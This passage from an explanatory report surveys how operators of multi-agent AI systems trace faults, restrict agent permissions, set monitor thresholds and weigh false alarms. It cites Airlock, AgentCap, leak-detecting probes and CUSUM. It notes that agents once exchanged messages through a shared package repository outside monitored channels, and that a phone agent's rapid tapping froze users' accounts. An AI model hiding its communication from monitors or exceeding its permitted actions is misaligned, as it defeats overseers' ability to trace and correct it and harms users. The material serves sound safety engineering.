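| Pause the travel agent | Ticket purchase and room request | 4 |
| Hold the ticket purchase | Ticket purchase | 1 |
| Hold the room request | Room request | 1 |
| Pause the assistant | Client email and answers to colleagues | 6 |
| Withdraw the assistant's right to email clients | Client email | 2 |

Pausing both agents costs 10. Holding the purchase, holding the request and withdrawing the email permission together cost 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, and the assistant keeps answering colleagues.

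We can check that no cut has a lower cost by treating each cost as the capacity of a pipe. The largest flow from the fault to the protected actions always equals the lowest cost of any cut. One unit can flow through the purchase, one through the request and two through the email, so the lowest cost is 4.

Airlock finds this flow in about 0.03 milliseconds if each switch acts at a single agent or destination and switches at the same place are nested or don't overlap. Pausing the travel agent and holding its purchase are nested because the pause also blocks the purchase. Cancelling a password shared by several agents breaks the first condition because it cuts links in several places. The problem is then NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly, and Airlock uses a slower exact search instead.

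A switch is useless if it takes effect after the ticket has been bought. Airlock therefore counts switch a as blocking an action only if

t_now + β + L(a) < d

where d is the earliest time the action could happen, L(a) is how long the switch's site should need to respond, and β is a margin for planning. Suppose the purchase is 0.6 seconds away, the other two actions are much later, and β is 0.05 seconds. If the payment site needs 0.8 seconds to respond, holding the purchase is too slow. If the travel agent's own site needs 0.4 seconds, pausing the agent works, because 0.45 is less than 0.6. The cheapest cut is now to pause the travel agent and withdraw the email right, at a cost of 4 + 2 = 6.

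The evidence for the deadline test is thin. When Zhan and colleagues delayed every command by four seconds, a tainted action got through in 1 of 12 runs without the test and in none with it. At shorter delays, the two versions performed equally well.

Airlock's estimates of how much healthy work will be lost are also rough. They count only work that is running now, so withdrawing a right from an idle agent appears to lose almost nothing, even if the agent has hours of work planned. Across 172 runs, the rank correlation between estimated and actual lost work was only 0.13. In a later check on the same kind of data, basing the estimates on the work the agent could still be expected to do raised the correlation to 0.7. A bad estimate makes Airlock stop more healthy work than necessary, but doesn't let tainted actions through.

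### Temporary holds until every site confirms

Agents keep working while Airlock's commands are on their way. The travel agent might message a third agent about Thursday just before the order to pause arrives, which would make the cut out of date.

Airlock deals with this by at first holding more than is probably necessary. It applies the first cut and labels every execution that the fault could still reach, so that the sites hold whatever those executions try to send. If a protected action is too close to stop safely, Airlock also holds everything leaving the tainted work. Each site confirms its orders and reports its current position in its log. The coordinator reads every log up to that position, recalculates what is tainted, and checks that no open path leads to a protected action. Once the check succeeds, Airlock recalculates the minimum cut and lifts the holds it no longer needs. If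 a site doesn't answer, all the holds stay in place.

Zhan and colleagues prove that no tainted protected action can happen after the check succeeds, as long as the alarm identified the true origins and every action passes through the system. Such actions can still happen before then. In the main tests, the median wait for the check to succeed was 0.18 seconds, and nine out of ten runs took 0.55 seconds or less.

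### Comparisons with cancelling and rolling back

Zhan and colleagues compared Airlock with existing controls in workflows of seven agents on three sites. Scripted workers replaced language models so that every response faced exactly the same fault. Every response also received the same correct alarm. A run counted as contained if no tainted protected action happened between the alarm and the end of the run. The researchers also measured how much of the healthy work at risk of interruption finished without being redone.

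One comparison was between Airlock and A2A, a protocol through which agents hand work to each other. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that A2A's unit of work is the task, and the cancel command in Google Cloud's *Method* applies to a single task. A2A has no control for finding the other agents that used a task's output, so an operator can either cancel the faulty agent's tasks or list everyone's tasks and cancel them all. The other comparison was with LangGraph, which can cancel a run, block a step and resume, or go back to a saved checkpoint.

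| Response | Wrong-content faults contained | Healthy work kept without redoing it (median) |
|---|---|---|
| A2A, block the faulty output | 0 of 42 | 100% |
| A2A, cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| A2A, cancel all | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| LangGraph, block and resume | 6 of 18 | No median given |
| LangGraph, cancel the run | 18 of 18 | 0% |
| LangGraph, return to a checkpoint | 18 of 18 | 16% |
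| Airlock, full quarantine | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Airlock, minimum cut | 42 of 42 | 100% |

The 16% figure slightly understates how well checkpoints worked, because LangGraph eventually finished a median of 100% of the healthy tasks. It had to rerun 111 tasks to do so and repeated 25 outside actions. LangChain's *Use time travel* warns that replaying from a checkpoint repeats every later model call and API request (a request to another program), possibly with different results. That may be fine for drafting a report, but repeating a booking could leave the office with two train tickets.

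A service that rejects duplicate requests may still accept a repeated request from an agent restored from a checkpoint. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the agent may word the request slightly differently, so the server treats it as new. The survey also cites a security analysis of five frameworks in which rollback led to a double payment.

The gap between 83% and 100% overstates the difference between Airlock's two responses. When Zhan and colleagues compared matching runs, the minimum cut kept 2.9 percentage points more healthy work, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.46).

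A further comparison used Airlock's own supervising programs for every response, so that only the choice of what to stop differed. Cutting the source's future links, as G-Safeguard does, contained the fault in 12 of 54 runs. Blocking the source's output contained it in 3, and halting the source's whole team contained it in 15. Stopping every task that came later in the plan contained it in all 54 but kept a median of 38% of the healthy work. Both of Airlock's responses again contained the fault in every run, and they kept medians of 83% and 100% of that work.

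Two simpler versions of Airlock did almost as well. One held tainted files and actions without pausing any agent. It contained the fault in all 54 runs and kept a median of 94%. The other picked switches one at a time by their cost per blocked link and matched the minimum cut. Most of the benefit seems to come from tracing, and finding the exact minimum adds little in networks this small.

The low scores for G-Safeguard and for blocking the source apply only to faults that have already spread. Zhan and colleagues present Xie and colleagues' approach as source blocking, but its claim-checking layer screens messages before any agent reads them. If that layer recognises the wrong date in time, the error doesn't spread and no tracing is needed.

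The minimum cut clearly outperformed full quarantine in one extreme test, where every tainted execution also took undeclared actions and started new tasks, up to a limit of 200. Both responses contained the fault in all ten runs, but full quarantine kept 54% of the healthy work and the minimum cut kept 100%. When faults spread less aggressively, neither response was clearly better. In 1,860 simulated comparisons with spreading faults, the minimum cut contained the fault in 0.91 percentage points more runs but kept 0.76 points less work. An operator with an ordinary office network has little reason to start with anything more complicated than full quarantine.

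### A wrong booking in real meeting rooms

Zhan and colleagues also tested Airlock with language models, in an application much like the office example. Agents read a shared calendar, set the lamps in three meeting rooms and posted announcements. An assistant answered six questions about the day's schedule, and a lobby agent ran its own lamps without reading the calendar. The researchers corrupted one booking at the point where either the planning agent or a single room's agent read it, and raised the alarm 20 seconds later.

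The agent that read the corrupted booking accepted it in every faulted run, with all six model set-ups. Without a defence, the agents made 135 wrong lamp changes and announcements after the alarm, but with either of Airlock's responses they made none. The smart-home software's own records also showed that no lamp had changed without a logged command.

When the fault entered through the planning agent, full quarantine silenced the assistant. The minimum cut blocked only the protected actions, and the assistant still answered five of the six questions correctly. The one it missed was about the room with the corrupted booking.

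In the smart-home service with the desk lamp, the assistant's shared memory had already stored the bad schedule when the late alarm came, so none of its later answers were correct. Full quarantine stopped those answers, but the minimum cut let about 33 per run through because the operator had not marked answers as protected. When the alarm came before the assistant read the schedule, simply blocking the schedule worked best. All 45 answers were correct, compared with an average of 9 under either of Airlock's responses, which usually came too late to stop the first read.

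### Alarms that point to the wrong place

It is a lot to assume that the alarm will be correct. Airlock can raise its own alarm when an agent exceeds its permissions or limits, and it caught 35 of 36 such faults. But a wrong date breaks neither kind of rule. The operator may first learn of the error when a traveller complains about a ticket, and won't know from the complaint where the date came from.

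Airlock can then follow the arrows backwards and rank the possible origins. In simulations, the true origin ranked first in 37% of cases and in the top three in 97%. In 36 runs on real computers with only one known symptom, the true origin always ranked second, behind the symptom itself. Starting from the top-ranked candidate contained the fault in 27 of these runs. All nine failures were in a workflow where a faulty plan had also fed other branches, which a forward trace from the symptom doesn't reach.

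In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), every method identified the faulty step much less accurately than the faulty agent. Direct screening by a language model, for example, found the right agent in 53% of one set of logs and the right step in 19%. If an operator knows only which agent was at fault, Airlock would have to treat everything that agent produced as tainted, including the correct entries.

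Airlock also assumes that faulty agents don't try to evade it. It tracks only what passes through its supervising programs. If agents exchange messages another way, as OpenAI's agents did through a shared package repository in July 2026, the graph may lack the arrows needed to trace a fault.

Large networks cause problems even when the agents cooperate. Zhan and colleagues ran a 63-agent job over 16, 32 and 63 sites, and the coordinator couldn't read the logs fast enough. With 63 sites, the typical delay was 52 to 91 seconds. The fault was contained in only one of the 22 runs, which used 16 sites, and in none of the six runs with 63 sites. But Airlock never reported a fault as contained when it wasn't. The researchers blame the coordinator's single database and suggest dividing the work.

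The failure is also a reason to distrust the simulations of large networks. The simulator had predicted that every matching run at 32 sites would be contained, but none of the ten was. The prediction was wrong because the simulator assumes that the coordinator can read every log entry immediately.

### Repairing what agents remember

Stopping the ticket purchase doesn't correct the assistant's memory of a Thursday meeting. Airlock leaves that correction to other tools. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes one that uses the same kind of graph. The tool starts from a memory already known to be faulty and follows the recorded links to claims, plans, actions and newer memories. It keeps any claim, plan or answer that an unaffected source also supports. It then deletes the faulty memory and reruns only the affected steps that lead to the final answer.

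This method produced a correct answer in 85.3% of 150 test cases with planted faults, compared with 77.3% when a language model judged what to repair, and used about 42% fewer model calls. But the error returned in 26.6% of the repaired cases when the same request ran again with the repaired memory, compared with 12.1% for the language-model judge. The rate was 78.1% when the faulty memory was an outdated record that an earlier deletion or update had failed to remove. Rerunning almost every step lowered the overall rate to 7.1%, but took about 24 model calls per case instead of 6.

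One weakness is the lenient test for independent support. A plan with both a destination and a budget survives if one unaffected source supports the destination, even if the budget came from the faulty memory. The method also needs a complete record of what each step used. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) notes that recovery in general covers only the descendants of a fault that someone has discovered.

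There is little other evidence to compare these results with. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey from two months earlier, found 27 works on recovery. None of them reported how often recovery succeeds, how much it loses or what resources it uses.

### What a false alarm would cost

Zhan and colleagues report no runs with a false alarm, but their results for the desk-lamp service allow an estimate. None of the responses checks whether the alarm is right, so a false alarm should stop the same work as a true one. If the schedule had been correct all along, the work lost would be the difference between a run with no defence and a run with each response:

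| Response to the late alarm | Let through if the schedule is wrong | Lost if the schedule is right |
|---|---|---|
| Block the schedule | 13 lamp commands, 33 answers | Nothing |
| Cut the planner's future links | 11 lamp commands, 33 answers | 2 lamp commands |
| Block all device commands | 33 answers | 13 lamp commands, 10 automation commands |
| Full quarantine | Nothing | 13 lamp commands, 33 answers |
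| Minimum cut | About 33 answers | 13 lamp commands |

Halting everything would lose all the lamp commands, answers and automation commands. The responses that disrupt the least after a false alarm also stop the least after a real one. The minimum cut is a reasonable compromise if wrong answers do little harm, but in an office where colleagues act on those answers, full quarantine may be worth the extra disruption.

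The minimum cut kept 100% of healthy work in the main tests, but that figure doesn't account for false alarms. It doesn't count tainted tasks as healthy, and Airlock gives them no value when it chooses what to stop. If the alarm is false, though, the tainted tasks are healthy too. At a typical late alarm in the seven workflows, five tasks were tainted, about half as many as the fault would eventually reach, so a false alarm under full quarantine would stop roughly ten good tasks in workflows of 9 to 34. One remedy would be to value tainted work at its normal value times the probability that the alarm is false.

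Even a correct alarm can stop good work, because the graph records what an agent received but not whether it affected what the agent did. In a trial with three commercial coding agents, one reviewer received an outdated document three times. Airlock, which ran without enforcing its decisions, marked 11 of the 22 entries on the agents' shared board as tainted. It also recalculated its response 23 times when agents opened tainted material to repair it.

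Some responses are harder to undo than others if they turn out to be mistakes. An operator who cancelled tasks can start them again. Under the minimum cut, Airlock can lift a temporary hold on a ticket purchase, but withdrawing a right is permanent. If the alarm about Thursday was wrong, the assistant still can't email clients until somebody gives it a new permission.

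## Reducing an agent's permissions in steps

An operator who can withdraw a single permission can respond to an alarm before being sure it is right. When an alarm fires on the scheduling agent's Thursday entry, the operator could require a person to approve the agent's client emails and leave its other work alone. This keeps the wrong date from reaching the client if the alarm is right, and only delays a few emails if it is false. Unlike an isolated agent, the scheduling agent also keeps producing work that can clear it of suspicion.

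To put this in numbers, let q be the probability that the agent is faulty, h the harm a restriction prevents if it is, and c the cost of the restriction if it isn't. The restriction is worthwhile when q · h exceeds (1 − q) · c, which is the same as

q > c ÷ (c + h)

Suppose that approving emails by hand prevents 9 units of harm if the agent is harmful and causes 1 unit if it is not. The operator should start requiring approval once q, the probability that the agent is harmful, exceeds 10%. Suppose isolation prevents 12 units in the first case and causes 20 in the second. Compared with approval, it prevents 3 more units and causes 19 more, so q has to exceed 19 ÷ 22, or 86%, before isolation is the better choice. DynaTrust showed the same imbalance when it isolated agents after a single failed check.

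*The Agentic Company OS* (2026) describes four levels of permission for an agent: only drafting actions, acting after a person approves, acting with occasional spot checks, and acting freely. Each skill has its own level, so a sales agent might assess new customers freely but only draft contract terms. Software may lower a level, but only a person may raise it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, recommends demoting a skill after a single safety violation, which is reasonable if the demotion is one small step.

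### Permissions that outlast trust

Ordinary software often checks a user's permissions once, at login. An agent's reliability can change after that, for example when the agent reads a malicious web page, but its permissions stay the same. *SoK*, another survey (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), calls this the trust-authorisation mismatch. The same permission to read email lets an agent summarise meeting notes or collect password reset links.

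They propose checking each action against a ratio:

safety margin = trust ÷ risk

Trust is the product of scores for things like the source of the agent's information and the tool it wants to use. Risk is the highest of three scores for how confidential the data is, how hard the action is to undo, and how far its effects could spread. The agent may act if the ratio of trust to risk is high, must ask a person if it is moderate, and may not act if it is low.

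Shi and colleagues apply this to the Doubao AI Phone, whose built-in agent reportedly caused WeChat and Alipay to freeze users' accounts in December 2025. The agent had permission to tap the screen, and it tapped so fast when buying tickets that the apps flagged it as a malicious bot. They give its plan a trust score of 0.18 and the purchase a risk score of 0.9. The ratio of trust to risk is 0.2, below the threshold of 1.2, so their system would block the rapid taps and reduce the agent to an "Assist Mode", in which it could, for example, highlight buttons.

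They chose these values after the event, so the case illustrates the method but doesn't test it. The trust score also makes no difference at this threshold, because even perfect trust would give a ratio of only 1 ÷ 0.9 = 1.11, which is too low for the agent to make such a purchase on its own. That may be a sensible rule for payments, but it doesn't need a trust score.

### More trust, more disclosure

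The mismatch can also arise between agents, when one trusts another more than is warranted. *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reports a "trust-vulnerability paradox", in which more trust between agents improves task success but also leads them to reveal more than the task requires. In one scenario, a project manager's agent needs a team's total payroll for a budget, and the agent that holds the records may add names and individual salaries. The researchers tested 19 scenarios, setting the information-holding agent's trust in the other agent to three levels and measuring how often it revealed too much.

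| Model | Over-exposure at trust 0.1 | At 0.5 | At 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 22% | 71% |

The increase is less surprising than it looks, because the trust setting itself loosened the disclosure rules and made the holder's answers more detailed. The experiment mostly shows that agents disclose more under looser rules. The task success rates that Xu and colleagues quote for Llama-3-8B are identical to its over-exposure rates, so they can't count as separate evidence. The study therefore doesn't establish that trust helps agents finish tasks, though this is plausible.

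There is still good reason to keep trust and access separate, because an agent with a perfect record on calendar entries has no more need to see salaries than an unreliable one. Xu and colleagues tested two remedies, both of which add controls on disclosure itself. Splitting the sensitive data among several holders cut Llama's over-exposure rate at high trust from 71% to 38%, but raised it at low trust from 5% to 15%. A guardian agent that supervised disclosures cut the high-trust rate to 36%.

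### From five scores to a set of permissions

In *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026) claim to resolve the paradox by tying an agent's permissions to its weakest quality. They score each agent on five qualities, or layers: epistemic (whether its claims are right), behavioural (whether it cooperates), role, social and institutional. Each is a beta score with forgetting, in which a failure can count for more than a success.

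The next step lowers the score of any layer that depends on a weak one:

T̃ₗ = Tₗ · ∏ₖ (1 − Cₗₖ · (1 − Tₖ))

Here k runs over the layers before l, and Cₗₖ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how strongly layer l depends on layer k. If an agent scores 0.9 for role and 0.2 for epistemic reliability, and Cₗₖ is 0.5, its role score drops to 0.9 · (1 − 0.5 · 0.8) = 0.54.

A generalised mean then combines the layers:

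Φ = (Σₗ αₗ · T̃ₗᵖ)^(1/p)

The weights αₗ add up to 1 and shift towards the layers that caused recent failures. With p = 1, Φ is an ordinary weighted average. Nipu and colleagues use a negative p, which turns small scores into very large terms, so the lowest-scoring layer dominates the sum. As p goes to minus infinity, Φ approaches the lowest score.

Each permission has its own threshold, and an agent holds the permission only while Φ is above it. A permission can also require a minimum score in particular layers. The controller recalculates everything after each interaction. An operator might set the thresholds at 0.7 for emailing clients, 0.5 for changing the calendar and 0.3 for running at all, so that an agent loses these permissions in that order as its score falls.

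Suppose the scheduling agent cooperates and keeps to its role but often gets dates wrong. It scores 0.2 on the epistemic layer and 0.9 on the other four. The layers have equal weights and no dependence between them. For p = −6, the weighted sum is 0.2 · 0.2⁻⁶ + 0.8 · 0.9⁻⁶ = 3,125 + 1.5, and raising this to the power −1/6 gives 0.26.

| Combination | Φ | Rights the agent keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (p = 1) | 0.76 | All three |
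| p = −1 | 0.53 | Changing the calendar, running |
| p = −6 | 0.26 | None |
| Weakest link (p → −∞) | 0.20 | None |

The average hides the weak layer, but a simpler rule would also expose it. Requiring an epistemic score of at least 0.5 for client emails would block them whatever the average, and would leave the agent's other rights alone. This fits the idea of small restrictions better than a mean that removes all its rights.

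Nipu and colleagues tested their method in a simulation of one agent with made-up check results. After 80 steps, the agent's epistemic reliability fell from about 90% to 30%, while its behaviour stayed agreeable. With p = −6 and a threshold of 0.55, the controller withdrew a high-risk permission after 3.1 steps on average.

Such a quick response suggests the agent was already close to losing the permission while it was healthy. With the simulation's settings, three steps at the lower reliability would reduce the epistemic score only from about 0.75 to 0.68 on average. This can lower Φ by about a tenth at most, so Φ must typically have been about 0.61 or lower beforehand. An honest agent that close to the threshold could lose the permission through a short run of bad luck. Nipu and colleagues do not report how often agents wrongly lost permissions.

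The method also needs a working epistemic check. If no check compares calendar entries with the original emails, the scheduling agent keeps its high epistemic score and all its permissions.

### Refusals that lower the score

*AgentCap* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) uses real language models to test a system that includes stepped permissions. An agent has no standing rights and must obtain a short-lived permit for every tool call. Its trust score starts at 0.8. An anomaly cuts the score by 30%, and a normal outcome closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1. From the starting score, three anomalies in a row lower it to 0.56, then 0.39, then 0.27. The agent loses the right to write after the second anomaly and all its rights after the third.

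On AgentDojo, a collection of tasks with planted malicious instructions, the system cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 46% to 5% with GPT-4o and from 33% to zero with GPT-5.4. When there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell by 3 to 12 percentage points across two test collections. These results are for the whole system, which also makes other checks, such as where a payment's recipient came from, so they don't show how much the trust steps contribute.

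The steps could unfairly restrict honest agents because the system counts every refusal as an anomaly. In the sample banking policy, sending money requires a score of 0.8. If the system wrongly refuses one call from a new agent, the agent's score falls to 0.56 and takes 79 normal outcomes to return to 0.8. If the agent retries a payment before then, the system refuses it because of the low score and lowers the score again. Two such retries remove all the agent's rights, so one false alarm can lead to a complete shutdown without any new evidence against the agent.

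Occasional false alarms can have a similar effect. If the system wrongly treats 5% of an honest agent's calls as anomalies, the agent's long-run score averages about 0.39, which is too low to allow writing. Suresh and Gao tried 23 combinations of settings and never blocked the legitimate request, but each trial included only one, so the trials couldn't reveal a gradual decline. The operator could at least avoid the spiral by not counting refusals that result only from a low score.

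Another way to stop old alarms from accumulating is to attach the restriction to the task. *RATION* (2026) proposes a monitor that adds up risk during a task and intervenes when the total exceeds limits based on past runs of similar tasks. A false alarm would then presumably not carry over to the agent's next task.

### Passing penalties to dependent tools

An alarm about one agent is also weak evidence against the agents that used its output. Sharma, Uttam and Kumar (2026), in *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks*, apply a smaller penalty for this weaker evidence. They study mobile phone networks in which one company's agents use another company's tools, and score the tools from 0 to 100. A trusted tool is monitored more closely when its score falls below 70. Below 50 it may be restricted to read-only access, and below 20 it may lose all access.

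When a tool's score drops by P₀, a tool h links away that depends on it loses

penalty = P₀ · γʰ

where γ is a damping factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.5, a drop of 18 points costs direct users of the tool 9 points, their users 4.5, and the next group 2.25. The penalties stop after three links. In the office, the booking agent would lose half as many points as the scheduling agent, instead of escaping blame or taking all of it.

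In simulations with γ = 0.5, recall was 91.7% and precision 68.3%, so almost a third of the restricted tools were healthy. Sharma and colleagues call this 31.7% a false positive rate, but that term usually means the share of healthy tools that were restricted, which could be much lower. The precision also depends on the researchers' assumption that each tool a penalty reached had a 30% chance of developing its own fault.

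Raising γ to 0.9 restricted more tools but reduced the share of wrong restrictions to 19.5%. For safety-critical services, Sharma and colleagues suggest a low γ in their text but a high one in their table of advice, so it isn't clear which they recommend.

Removing duplicate penalties is a clearer improvement. One faulty update can make a tool's advice unusual and also worsen the network's performance, so the tool would be penalized twice for the same fault. Sharma and colleagues count only the larger penalty if both follow from the same action within 60 seconds. This cut spurious revocations from 4.1% to 1.8%. A similar rule would help the honest scheduling agent whose calendar service went down, since its five failed entries would count as one.

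Moving in steps also delays the restriction. However far a trusted tool's score falls, it first spends at least 24 hours under monitoring, when it can still write. In the paper's worked example, a faulty tool made 847 configuration changes in 72 hours. At that pace, it would make about 280 more before the restriction began, unless the agents reacted to the warning and stopped using it. An operator who wants small first steps should therefore make the first one an immediate hold on the most harmful action.

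### When the blocked action can't wait

Sharma and colleagues accept many wrong restrictions because they consider them self-correcting, arguing that a restricted tool keeps its read access and resumes full operation at the next clean evaluation. But under their own rules, the tool normally needs a good enough score and an operator's approval before it can write again, and then 14 days without an anomaly to become trusted. A wrong restriction therefore stays in place while the operator is asleep or busy, even if the tool would now perform well.

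Even an immediate correction would restore only the agent's permissions, not undo the harm done while they were reduced. Suppose a false alarm has left the scheduling agent with read access only, and the client moves Tuesday's meeting forward to this afternoon. The agent can see the new time but can't change the calendar, so a colleague misses the meeting, even if the agent regains write access that evening. Similarly, a tool without write access can't redirect traffic when part of a phone network fails, and calls drop in the meantime.

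Sharma and colleagues assume that alternatives remain available while a tool is restricted, but their simulation doesn't count any harm from blocked writes, so it can't show whether mistaken restrictions did little harm. In the calculation at the start of this section, c would include the harm from urgent work left undone. If holding a healthy agent's calendar change does 30 units of harm instead of 1, and holding a faulty agent's change still prevents 9, the operator should hold a change only when the agent is more than 77% likely to be faulty.

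Shi and colleagues' risk score has a similar gap, because it measures how hard an action is to undo but not how hard it is to make up for a missed one. An operator could estimate both for each permission and arrange a substitute, such as a second agent or a person on call, where delay would be harmful. Restrictions should also distinguish between kinds of write operations. If the travel agent has bought a ticket for the wrong day, blocking all its writes stops it from buying another ticket but also from cancelling the first one before the refund deadline.

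## How many false alarms a network can bear

Delaying one refund does little harm, but halting a whole network on every alarm can do far more. Supporters of early automatic halts accept this because, they argue, a cascade spreads faster than anyone can investigate it, so missing one does more harm than many needless stops. OWASP's advice to pause on anomalies leans toward this view. Critics expect almost all the alarms to be false and the network to become useless. Brooker's complaint that breakers turn partial failures into complete ones is a version of this objection. Who is right depends mainly on how rare harmful runs are, how many calls a run contains, how much harm each kind of mistake does, and how fast a fault grows.

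### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an office's agents complete 10,000 runs in a year, and 10 of those runs are harmful. A detector has 90% recall and a false positive rate of 2% per run, which is lower than LumiMAS achieved on any type of failure. It would raise 9 true alarms and about 200 false ones (2% of the 9,990 healthy runs), so its precision would be 9 ÷ 209, or about 4%.

In general, if a share π of runs is harmful, r is the recall and f the false positive rate, then

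precision = π · r ÷ (π · r + (1 − π) · f)

The same formula is easier to use in odds form. An alarm multiplies the odds that a run is harmful by r ÷ f. Here that factor is 45, which raises the odds from 1:999 to about 1:22, or about 22 false alarms for each true one. Perfect recall would add only one true alarm a year, whereas halving the false positive rate would remove 100 false ones.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes this argument about computer break-ins. It imagines a site that produces a million log records a day, with two intrusions that each leave traces in ten records. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, it could raise no more than one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. With one false alarm per 1,000 harmless records, only about 2% of its alarms would be real.

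People also start to ignore alarms that are often false. Axelsson knew of no experiments on this with intrusion alarms, but studies of power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half its warnings are false. He also repeats advice to burglars, dating from at least 1948, to break in during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms. Ignoring a real alarm is as bad as missing the fault, so a high false positive rate eventually lowers recall too.

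The argument is much weaker where faults are common. In Ma and colleagues' discount workflow, 38 of 150 runs ended with a misleading email. If a quarter of runs are harmful, 94% of the alarms from the detector in the example are correct, and halting on them is easy to defend. But an operator with a workflow that bad should repair it first, and the base-rate problem returns once the repair makes harmful runs rare.

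### From calls to runs

Many detectors check every call, so false alarms add up over a run. If they are independent and a run has n calls, the share of healthy runs with at least one false alarm is

run rate = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

where f is now the false positive rate per call. For runs of 100 calls:

| False positive rate per call | Healthy runs with at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 5% | 99.4% |
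| 1% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% |

To keep false halts to 1% of such runs, the detector can be wrong about only one healthy call in 10,000.

In practice, false alarms are rarely independent. One oddly worded document might trigger ten flags in the same run and none anywhere else, in which case fewer runs have a false alarm than the table suggests. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) points out that the rate per scored item therefore doesn't determine the risk of at least one alarm in a task. An operator has to measure that risk directly.

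In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, Raghav (2026) tested a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, as a way to detect leaks. In each test episode, one agent held a secret that its operator had told it never to share, and in most episodes another agent kept asking for it, for up to 20 rounds. The probe scored each call before the model had written anything, and Raghav set the threshold to flag 5% of benign calls. On new episodes with Qwen3-32B, the probe flagged 31 of the 38 calls that leaked the secret, or 82%.

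The monitor raised at least one flag in 59% of the 51 episodes in which the other agent pressed for the secret and the first agent never leaked it. Such pressure is unusual, so a better guide to ordinary work is a set of 19 control episodes in which nobody asked for the secret. Of these, 12 (63%) also had a flag, although with so few episodes the true rate could be anywhere from about 41% to 81%.

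Clustering of the flags only slightly reduced the share of episodes with at least one flag. The episodes in which the agent refused had a median of 23 scored calls, so if flags had occurred independently at a rate of 5% per call, about 69% of those episodes would have had at least one.

Raghav tried a stricter threshold for halting an agent, which flagged 2 of the 51 refusing episodes. It caught 10 of the 38 leaking episodes (26%) at or before the leak. Even this result is somewhat optimistic because Raghav chose the threshold on the test episodes to show the trade-off. A threshold set on the training episodes flagged 29% of refusing episodes instead of the intended 5%.

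Leaks were also common in this test and occurred in 38 of the 89 episodes where the other agent asked. If only one run in 1,000 contained a leak, fewer than 1% of the halts under the strict threshold would be justified.

The probe also distinguished poorly between forbidden and permitted disclosures. In further episodes where the operator allowed sharing, it flagged at least 97% of the disclosures made right after the agent read the secret. A network whose agents pass on confidential values as part of their job would therefore get many more false alarms.

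### What each mistake costs

The rule for withdrawing a permission also applies to halting a whole run. If C is the cost of halting a healthy run and L is the loss that a halt would prevent in a harmful one, halting is the better choice when the probability p that the run is harmful satisfies

p > C ÷ (C + L)

In the example with 10,000 runs, an alarm means that p is about 4%, so the operator should halt if L is more than 22 times C. Supporters of early halts therefore assume that a cascade does more damage than 22 needless stops. That is probably true of a leaked client list but seems false for a wrong train ticket, so a single threshold for the whole office would be wrong for one of them.

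L includes only future harm, so a late alarm has a lower L than an early one and needs stronger evidence to justify a halt.

C isn't fixed either, because the same staff have to handle all the halts. At an hour each, the 209 alarms would take one person more than five working weeks a year.

A smaller response, such as holding one email, needs less evidence. The operator can also require a second check before halting. If that check has the same recall and false positive rate as the first, and its errors are independent, about 8 true alarms and 4 false ones would remain. Precision would rise from 4% to 67%, but the network would miss roughly one more harmful run a year.

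Independent errors are hard to get, though. Raghav paired the probe with two text-based detectors, one at a time, and halted an episode only when both members of a pair flagged the same call. With the same limit on false halts, the best pair caught 9 leaking episodes, while the probe alone caught 10. Both detectors in each pair used the same conversation. Raghav recommends a low threshold for sending calls to a reviewer who has different information, and a high one for halting the agent. In the office, the second check should use the client's original email instead of the agents' messages.

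### Waiting for more evidence

An operator who doubts a single alarm can wait to see whether others follow. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" as a middle course between responding to every signal, which is expensive because most are false, and ignoring them, which makes the detector useless. CUSUM (cumulative sum), a standard method for evidence that arrives step by step, keeps a running total and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

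Let f₀(x) be the probability of observing x in healthy work, and f₁(x) its probability after a fault has started. The evidence from one step is

ℓ(x) = ln(f₁(x) ÷ f₀(x))

This is positive if x is more likely after a fault and negative if it is more likely in healthy work. CUSUM starts with W₀ = 0 and updates the total after every step:

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ℓ(xₙ))

The alarm fires when Wₙ reaches the threshold b. Wₙ can't fall below zero, so a long healthy record can't offset later evidence of a fault, whereas it can in a beta score without forgetting.

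Suppose a detector flags 10% of healthy steps and 50% of steps after a fault. A flag then adds ln(0.5 ÷ 0.1) = 1.61 to the total, and a step without a flag subtracts 0.59. With a threshold of 4, five steps might look like this:

| Step | Flag | Evidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | −0.59 | 0 |
| 2 | Yes | +1.61 | 1.61 |
| 3 | No | −0.59 | 1.02 |
| 4 | Yes | +1.61 | 2.63 |
| 5 | Yes | +1.61 | 4.24 (alarm) |

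D, the average evidence per step after a fault, measures how well the detector separates faulty work from healthy work. Here D = 0.5 · 1.61 − 0.5 · 0.59, or about 0.5. In healthy work the average is −0.37, so the total keeps returning to zero. The survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) identifies D as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

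The threshold determines both the false alarms and the delay. To get an average of at least γ steps between false alarms, the operator can set b = ln γ, as *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) explains. After a fault, the total climbs by about D per step, so it reaches the threshold after roughly

delay ≈ ln γ ÷ D

steps. Raising b by 1 therefore makes false alarms about e times (2.7 times) rarer and adds about 1/D steps of delay.

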